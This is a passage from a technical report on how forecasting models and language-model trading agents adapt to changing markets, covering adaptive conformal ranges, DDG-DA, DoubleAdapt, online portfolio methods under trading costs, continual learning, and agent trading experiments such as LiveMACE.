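where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ at 0.005. A miss therefore lowers aₜ from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Ten misses in a row would bring it down to 5.5%, so the program would use the 94.5th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th.

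Over T days, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT) = 181/T,

however the market behaves. After ten years, that is still seven percentage points, so a method with a 10% target could have missed 17% of the time. A larger step size tightens the guarantee but makes the ranges jump around more. The guarantee also says nothing about whether the ranges are useful. A program that gave an infinitely wide range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would meet the target perfectly.

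The method did better in practice than the worst case suggests. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily squared returns of 12 shares with a GARCH model that they refitted to the last 1,250 trading days, and measured how often the ranges contained the actual value over two-year periods. Fixed ranges clearly failed for four shares they show, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive ranges contained the actual value close to 90% of the time for these four and performed well for the other eight. These results are evidence about forecasting risk. Such forecasts could help a trader cut positions in time, but they don't provide a trading edge.

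### Training a system to anticipate change

The methods so far respond to change after it appears in the data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, tried to anticipate it. They argued that most drift in share data is gradual and follows patterns, so a neural network can learn which parts of the past the coming month will resemble. Training works as follows:

1. For each 20-day trading period, the program collects the two years of data before it.
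2. The network measures how similar past periods are to recent ones and gives each past observation a weight.
3. The program fits a linear model to the weighted data.
4. It measures the linear model's errors over the next 20 days and adjusts the network to make them smaller.

The linear model is used only to train the network. It has an exact solution, so the program can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error. Once the network is trained, its weights can guide the training of any forecasting model.

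Li and colleagues trained the network on periods from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on Chinese shares from 2016 to 2020. The simulated portfolio held the 50 shares with the best forecasts, and trading costs were 0.2%. The returns below are yearly returns in excess of the return on the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized Chinese companies. All methods except the adaptive forest and Condor used LightGBM, a forecasting model based on decision trees.

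| Method | Rank correlation | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling refit, equal weights | 0.118 | 17.5% | 1.51 |
| Linearly declining weights | 0.123 | 17.4% | 1.46 |
| Exponential weights | 0.123 | 18.5% | 1.59 |
| Adaptive random forest, with drift detectors | 0.124 | 19.9% | 1.88 |
| Condor, which reuses earlier models | 0.127 | 21.6% | 2.11 |
| DDG-DA | 0.131 | 25.7% | 2.41 |

DDG-DA beat exponential weighting with all seven forecasting models tested, but its lead was largest with LightGBM, at 7.1 percentage points a year. The median gain across the seven was only 1.3 points. Because the test lasted five years, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45.

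At the start of the Chinese market crash in early 2016, for example, the network gave extra weight to earlier periods of falling prices, whereas simple exponential weighting would have favoured the latest data. The network's approach requires a similar earlier period. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DDG-DA had no consistent advantage on four artificial datasets where the relation changed abruptly and at random. The network also stays fixed after training, so the method relies on the pattern of change staying the same.

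Zhao, Kong and Shen (2023), in *DoubleAdapt*, started from a cheaper approach, which is to update an existing model on the latest 20 trading days instead of retraining it on all the history. The danger is that one unusual month can mislead the model. DoubleAdapt adds two trained components to reduce this risk:

- The *data adapter* transforms the new month's inputs and returns to look more like the data that the next month will bring. It applies the same transformation to the next month's inputs and reverses the change to the returns when the model makes its forecasts.
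- The *model adapter* supplies starting weights from which the forecasting model can adjust to the new month in a single training step.

Once the next month's returns are known, DoubleAdapt adjusts both components to reduce the forecast errors, so it continues to learn how to adapt, unlike DDG-DA.

Zhao and colleagues tested it from January 2017 to July 2020 on the CSI 300 and CSI 500. The table gives results for one type of neural network, averaged over ten runs. Its correlations are between forecast and actual returns across shares, and its return figures are yearly returns above the index.

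| Method | CSI 300: correlation | CSI 300: return | CSI 500: correlation | CSI 500: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling refit on all history | 0.063 | 9.3% | 0.067 | 12.0% |
| DDG-DA | 0.062 | 9.7% | 0.067 | 12.6% |
| Simple monthly update | 0.063 | 11.7% | 0.064 | 16.3% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.069 | 13.0% | 0.069 | 17.5% |

Most of the extra return came from the simple monthly update, which added 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points to the rolling refit's return. DoubleAdapt's two components added a further 1.3 and 1.2 points. Updating took roughly one minute for the whole CSI 300 test, compared with 100 minutes for repeated retraining.

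DDG-DA did much worse here than in its original test. Across four types of neural network and two indexes, its forecasts correlated slightly less with returns than the rolling refit's in all eight comparisons, although its portfolios earned more in six. This suggests that DDG-DA's advantage depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the new test used different inputs and fewer shares.

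DoubleAdapt helped most when change was gradual. Zhao and colleagues ranked the 20-day periods by how much a simple update improved the next period's forecasts. In the quarter where the update helped most, which they labeled gradual shifts, DoubleAdapt raised the correlation from 0.064 to 0.076. In the quarter where the update helped least or did harm, labeled abrupt shifts, the correlation rose only from 0.069 to 0.070. The labels are questionable because noise can also make an update fail. Whatever the cause, the trained components did little when the latest data were a poor guide.

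### What survives trading costs

Two comparisons from late 2026 test online portfolio methods with trading costs. Xie and colleagues charged 0.1% for moving money from one share to another. The table shows final wealth, starting from 1, in four of their nine datasets. Exponentiated gradient and online Newton step shift money toward recent winners. OLMAR-2 and AOLNPM rely on shares returning to their recent average price, and AOLNPM trades only when the forecast gain exceeds the cost.

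| Method | US, 1962–84 | US, 2008–16 | China, 2014–18 | US, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 14.5 | 2.19 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| Equal weights, rebalanced daily | 26.2 | 2.37 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 26.3 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| Online Newton step | 94.0 | 4.76 | 2.71 | 1.47 |
| OLMAR-2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AOLNPM | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

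The early results for the reversal methods can't be real profits. The simulation ignores the effect of the trades on prices, so it turns one dollar into ten quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world. The forecasts did have some predictive value, though. In 1962–84, the share with the highest forecast achieved 30% of its predicted lead over the average share. The figure was 14% in another US dataset from 1985 to 2010, zero in 2008–16 and −3% in 2019–23. The datasets contain different companies, which may account for some of the decline, but competition would also produce a decline like this.

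Trading costs and the missing signal both contributed to the later losses. In the 2008–16 data, AOLNPM replaced about 70% of its portfolio every day, which cost roughly 18% a year. Without those costs, its final wealth would have been about 1.1 instead of 0.25, still only half of what buying and holding earned.

AOLNPM's cost rule failed because it assumed that predicted gains would fully come true. If only a fraction β of a predicted gain comes true, a trade is worthwhile only if the predicted gain exceeds the cost divided by β. With a cost of 0.1% and a β of 0.15, the predicted gain must exceed 0.67%, so a trader who required only 0.1% would make many losing trades. Xie and colleagues' method estimates β for each stock by checking whether the forecast or an assumption of no change has recently predicted better. It beat AOLNPM on all nine datasets and traded less, but it took several hundred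 days to learn. In the three recent datasets in the table, it still earned less than buying and holding.

Liu and Hsieh charged about twice as much for the same trade in their tests, and the reversal methods also failed there. On 30 large US shares from March 2021 to February 2024, OLMAR lost 39% and two similar methods lost 88% and 89%. Cover's universal portfolio gained 49%, Hedge 21% and fixed share 18%. Six of the eight candidates that Hedge combined earned more than Hedge itself.

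On 481 shares from the S&P 500 between January 2020 and August 2026, Hedge gained 567% and fixed share 461%, compared with 205% for the universal portfolio. These figures overstate every method's returns, because Liu and Hsieh removed the shares that had joined or left the index, and companies often leave after doing badly. Hedge was also far riskier than the universal portfolio, so its Sharpe ratio was no better, at 0.74 compared with 0.75. In both tests, the weights on the eight candidates stayed nearly equal throughout, so fixed share hardly switched between them. The results are therefore poor evidence about its ability to track change in real markets.

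Trading costs do little harm to the universal portfolio and exponentiated gradient, largely because these methods barely adapt. Exponentiated gradient's results are almost identical to those of equal weights. Online Newton step is the main exception. It traded more actively and still beat buying and holding in seven of Xie and colleagues' nine datasets. Neither comparison includes Markov-switching models, DDG-DA or DoubleAdapt. DDG-DA's original results allow for costs of 0.2%, but its test and DoubleAdapt's ended in 2020, so they don't show whether the gains lasted once other traders could use the published code.

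## Updating language models and agents after deployment

The statistical methods above update small forecasting models. A trading system built around a language model has four places where it can adapt:

- the language model's weights;
- its context, which means the instructions, news, notes and trading records in its input;
- separate forecasting programs that the agent writes and refits;
- a general skill of adapting, which the model acquires beforehand by training on many different markets.

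Developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a good reason. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could corrupt the model, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

### Luck or change after ten losing trades

An adaptive system has to judge whether recent losses reflect a real change or chance. Suppose an agent makes even-money trades that win 55% of the time while it has an edge and 50% once the edge is gone. It initially assigns a 10% probability to the edge being gone, then loses ten trades in a row.

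The chance of ten straight losses is 0.45¹⁰, or 0.034%, with the edge and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.098%, without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the edge is gone is now

(0.10 × 0.098) / (0.10 × 0.098 + 0.90 × 0.034) = 24%.

The agent is still about three times as likely to have had bad luck as to have lost its edge. Ignoring trading costs, it should cut its Kelly stake only from 9.0% of its money to 7.6%.

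The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If the agent had started with a 30% probability that the edge was gone, it would now be at 55%.
- If a lost edge meant winning only 45% of trades, the 10% would have risen to 45%.
- If the ten trades were in shares with a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 2.7 independent trades, and the 10% would have risen only to about 13%.

The agent should also judge its whole record, not just its worst stretch. At 100 trades a day, a run of ten losses occurs about every 53 days even if its edge is intact.

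Many learning methods use exponential weighting instead of Bayes' rule. After each trade, they move the estimated win rate a fraction α of the way toward the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with an estimated win rate of 55%.

| α | Estimate after ten losses | Typical error from noise | Trades to adjust halfway to a new win rate |
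|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 17 points | 3 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 5 points | 34 |
| 0.002 | 54% | 1.6 points | 346 |

The fastest learner's estimated win rate falls close to zero, so it might start betting the other way. Even when nothing has changed, its typical error is over three times the five-point edge. The slowest learner's estimate barely moves during the losing run, but if its strategy stopped working, it would take 16 months at one trade a day to lower its estimate from 55% to 52.5%.

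An agent that applies Bayes' rule makes better use of the evidence but still has to wait for enough of it. If the edge has gone, an agent that starts out 10% sure of this needs about 1,030 trades on average to become 95% sure. If it instead abandoned the strategy at 50%, it would need only about 450 trades, but it would eventually abandon up to 11% of strategies that still have an edge.

### Changing the weights

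The most direct way to update a model is to keep training it. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages old skills because both depend on the same weights. *DYNA* (2026) describes two standard remedies. Replay mixes some of the original training examples with the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights by adding

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

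to the loss on the new data. Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one weight is nine times as important as another, and moving either would fit the new data equally well, the less important one moves nine times as far.

Both remedies protect whatever the model learned from the old data, including lessons a trader may want it to forget. The model should keep its arithmetic and its knowledge of accounting, but it should forget that shares rebound after a 5% fall if they no longer do. Someone has to decide which lessons to protect, and for trading patterns that again means judging whether recent failures reflect bad luck or a change in the market.

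Replay also requires the original data, which users of a model often don't have. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the weights a model uses to produce words that seldom appear in the new data. A one-line change to the training program removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Combined with replay, it removed 80% for a Qwen model trained on Korean. Nightly training on market reports would leave much of a model's vocabulary unused, so it could well cause this kind of forgetting.

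Continual training has already worked in at least one industrial setting. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on Bosch data from five years in which the company introduced new products while still making old ones. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. However, old market patterns may stop holding, whereas what a model learned about an old Bosch product stayed true for as long as Bosch made it.

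A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of equally difficult tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

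The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it kept the ant learning.

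Increasing model size may only delay loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. It began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Frontier models are far larger, and developers replace them often, so forgetting is probably the more urgent problem for a trader.

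### Temporary and self-generated updates

In test-time training, a program trains the model on the input it has just received, uses the updated model to answer, and then restores the old weights. For example, it might train a model to predict each of the past 60 days' prices from the days before, and then use it to forecast tomorrow's. *CLaaS* (2026) contrasts this with learning from feedback, which has to wait until the results of the model's predictions arrive. Restoring the weights prevents forgetting, but it also stops the model from building up knowledge from one day to the next.

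Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to write their own training data. Their system, SEAL, works like this when the model has to learn the facts in a passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several "self-edits", such as lists of what the passage implies.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
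4. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that produced the best copy.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the passage alone raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Fine-tuning it on SEAL's self-edits raised its accuracy to 47.0%, slightly higher than fine-tuning it on data written by GPT-4.1. But when the model learned a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the roughly 500 used in training one at a time would take four to six hours.

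Step 3 of SEAL needs a quick and reliable score. The questions and answers that came with the passages provided one, but a trading version would have to score each copy on its later profits. Over a month, the most profitable copy would often be the luckiest, and SEAL would train the model to write more self-edits like the one that produced that copy.

Perhaps the strongest work of 2026 on updating weights is *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), exploits the fact that a model often does much better after seeing an example. On a test of using software tools, a Qwen model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and 100% when it also saw an expert's answer. SDFT makes some of that improvement permanent:

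1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A second copy, which also sees the expert's answer, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word.
3. The training program moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second copy's.

With SDFT, the model learns from its own answers instead of copying the expert's wording, which disturbs its other abilities less. It learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill as soon as training on the next one began. On questions about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training, SDFT reached 89% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. SDFT required about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long. Its advantage grew with model size, from four points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion, which is encouraging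 for larger models.

Later work adds a control over how much each update changes the model. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original method as the maximum-plasticity option, because the second copy's behaviour is its complete target.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method is hard to apply to trading because it learns from an expert's answers, and after a market changes, nobody may know yet what the right trade is. A firm could use its own profitable trades as examples, but many of them will have made money by luck. The researchers leave learning from such noisy examples to future work.

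### A test on company filings

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating the small model Qwen3-8B on a task closer to trading. The model predicted from a US company's annual regulatory report whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports a year, in order from 2015 to 2020. After training on each year's reports, the researchers tested it on 50 other reports from every year.

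The study's version of SDFT did best on later years, where its accuracy rose to about 62%. Accuracy on later years fell with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, and with two methods that rewrite the model's instructions. A test-time training method averaged 47%, no better than the untrained model.

In the same study, GRPO was the best of the weight-updating methods at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, but it did badly on share prices. This makes sense because each Wikipedia answer is clearly right or wrong, while much of the reward on share prices depends on luck.

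The 62% is much less convincing:

- By the end of the sequence only 2020 was left to predict, so the score rests on about 50 reports and has a standard error of seven percentage points.
- Accuracy on past years stayed at about 50%. If the model had learned a lasting relation between reports and returns, it should have done better on those years too.
- A model can score 62% by always giving the same answer, if 62% of shares moved that way.

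This version of SDFT also differs from the original in that the second copy is the model from the previous year and is not given an expert's answer. The training therefore mainly keeps the model close to its old behaviour. That may be a sensible defence against noise, but it would slow the model's response to a real change.

### Notes and instructions

Changing a model's context takes less compute than updating its weights, and it takes effect immediately. To avoid catastrophic forgetting, the system in *DYNA* stores new information in an external database and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

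Instructions can also be overwritten. GEPA, one of the methods in the filings study, has a model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. It improved quickly on financial questions, then lost almost all of the gain when it optimized the same instructions for biology. On the company filings, GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis, and accuracy on later years fell because the instructions had overfitted, even though the weights hadn't changed.

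Evidence that memory helps in live trading is thin. Qian and colleagues credit memory for one agent's success in Agent Market Arena, but the agent's Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin over two months gives a t-statistic of only about 1. Another agent with a memory module lost money on Bitcoin with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### LiveMACE

A more careful experiment appeared in October 2026. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, had five models trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares from 13 April to 13 May. The prices were live but the money was simulated, with $10,000 in each account and a decision every four hours. Each model ran a basic agent with a fixed set of tools, and versions with one addition each:

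- *Tools*: a search system that finds further tools among about 300.
- *Memory*: a store of lessons that the agent can search and add to.
- *Rules*: a written policy with hard limits, such as a cap on any single holding, and softer preferences.
- *Team*: a manager agent that can consult specialists on news, analysis and criticism.

The table gives the basic agent's return and the change with each addition, in percentage points.

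| Model | Basic agent | Tools | Memory | Rules | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −2.1% | +9.9 | +2.9 | +5.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1% | +7.2 | +1.9 | +5.9 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.5% | +2.3 | −1.5 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.5% | – | −1.3 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | +6.8% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

Tools, rules and teams seem to help most models, but luck in the basic agents' results could explain much of this. Every addition helped Grok and DeepSeek, whose basic agents lost money, but hurt Qwen, whose basic agent did best. This pattern would be expected if luck in a single month determined each model's baseline. A second basic account for each model would have shown how much returns vary when nothing is added.

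The effects on risk were more consistent. With memory, the average loss in the worst periods shrank for all five models, and the largest fall from a peak shrank for four. With teams, the largest fall grew for all four models tested. Memory may have helped agents avoid repeating mistakes or just made them cautious. The narrow range of returns with memory, from 0.3% to 2.1%, is consistent with agents taking smaller positions.

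The agents used the same memory system very differently. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times in 30 days but stored only one lesson, roughly not to buy Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high. It usually concluded that it had nothing new to record. Gemini stored 93 lessons but received the lowest score for using them. Zhao and colleagues scored whether lessons were general, informative and put to use, but not whether an agent deleted lessons that had stopped working. Deleting them matters most in a changing market, because a memory that only grows will keep strategies that no longer work.

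A simpler weakness of written rules is that agents don't always follow them. The agents obeyed all the hard limits in 61% to 89% of decisions. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often broke the cap on single holdings because they miscalculated how large a position would be after the trade. A short program that checks each order before it goes out would prevent these violations without any learning.

### Programs that the agent refits

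An agent can also leave the estimating to a program. To follow the rebound rule, for instance, it might write code that finds every 5% fall in the past 120 days, calculates the average return on the next day, and sets the stake. It would then rerun the code each week on newer data. This approach uses the language model's strengths, such as programming and reading the news, without changing its weights.

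Refitting a small forecasting model from scratch avoids most of the problems of continual training. Dohare and colleagues note that developers usually incorporate substantial new data by discarding a network and training a new one on old and new data together. Retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars, but retraining a small forecasting model takes seconds. Because each refit starts with new weights, updates can't damage what an earlier version learned or gradually reduce the model's plasticity. The agent can also keep every earlier version in case an old regime returns.

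The agent can still misuse the program, as the mixed results of KellyBench's adaptive runs showed. Rewriting code takes so little effort that an agent may try many versions after every bad month and pick the luckiest. If it tests 20 independent versions on the past 60 days and none has a real edge, the best will still have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.8 on average. Limiting the number of versions, or running a final test on data the agent has never used, would reduce this risk.

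Updating a program and updating a model may become harder to distinguish. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model. But both that study and SEAL restrict self-edits to producing training data and settings for updating the weights.

### Learning to adapt in simulated markets

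Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing well in one environment. Meta-reinforcement learning uses many environments with different hidden rules and rewards the model for its total result in each, so the model has to learn to find out which rules apply. Zweiger and colleagues place SEAL in the same family because it learns how to learn from new text. DDG-DA and DoubleAdapt apply a similar idea to small forecasting models.

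In the example of the ten losing trades, a developer could train the agent by simulating a million strategies, removing the edge from 10% of them, and rewarding the agent for the logarithm of its final wealth. With enough training, the agent should learn to cut its stake to about 7.6% of its wealth after ten straight losses, as Bayes' rule implies, without further changes to its weights.

The agent then bets as if the simulator's assumptions were true. If 30% of real strategies have lost their edge instead of 10%, the right stake after ten losses is 4.5%, and the agent bets about 70% too much. If lost edges reverse instead of disappearing, and trades win only 45% of the time, the right stake is about 0.9%, and the agent bets eight times the right amount. More training in the same simulator would make the agent repeat these mistakes more consistently.

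Training on real history avoids invented rules but provides few examples of different regimes. If regimes last about three years, a century of prices covers only about 33.

Market simulators are meant to provide more variety. In older ones such as ABIDES, programmed traders with different strategies trade with each other, so the designers decide how the market behaves. For MarS, introduced in 2024, Microsoft researchers instead trained a generative model on records of real orders, much as developers train a language model on text. The model generates a simulated market one order at a time. Users can insert their own orders and see how the simulated market responds, which a replay of old prices can't show.

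A simulator trained on past orders reflects how past traders behaved, so it can't reliably show how rivals will respond once they discover a new agent's strategy, or what will happen under a policy that no one has tried. An agent may also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator that doesn't exist in any market. Developers can vary the speed and type of market change widely during training, which should make an agent more robust, though probably also more cautious. A stronger check is to test the agent in a simulator built on different principles, and then on real prices from after the training data ends.

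### Cost, speed, forgetting and audit

| Where the system adapts | Cost | Speed | Forgetting | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | Hours or longer for a large model | Serious risk | Hard, because any ability may have changed |
| Context | Low | Immediate | New notes can replace or bury old ones | Notes are readable, but their effect on a trade may be unclear |
| Refitted programs | Low | Seconds to minutes | Little, if the agent keeps old versions | Easiest, because anyone can rerun the code |
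| Training across many markets | Very high, mostly in advance | Fast once trained | Little while the weights stay fixed | Hard, because the rule for adapting is hidden in the weights |

Auditing is especially important when money is at stake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators test a fixed model, and their results hold until the next update. A model that learns during use has no fixed version for those results to describe. A trading firm faces a similar problem because confirming an edge can take years, while a model that changes every month has only a month's record in its current form.

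The firm can instead evaluate the whole updating procedure with walk-forward testing, repeatedly updating the system on data up to a date and testing it on the period that follows. This is practical for a small program that refits in seconds but expensive for a language model, and the test is valid only if the original model's training text ends before the test begins. Estimates that depend on recent returns therefore belong in a refitted program where possible. Facts the agent needs to read, such as a new central bank policy, fit better in its context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on natural disasters, supplying the right article gave 91% accuracy, slightly more than any method that changed the weights.

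### Nof1's plan

In May 2026, SUI Group said that Nof1's own models, unlike the fixed ones in Alpha Arena, would use an "open ended AI architecture which continually improves", with the aim of surpassing both human and algorithmic traders. For Season 2 of Alpha Arena, Nof1 plans to give the models web search, more time to reason and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Its planned public platform would include "coding agents for markets", which suggests that some adaptation may happen in programs the agents write.

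This is still a plan. The announcement doesn't specify whether the improvement would come from new weights, better memory or better code, and Nof1 has not published results for such a system. A profit alone would not show that continual improvement works, because web search or a rising market could also produce one. Nof1 could test whether the updates help by running a frozen copy of each model alongside the updated one under the same conditions.
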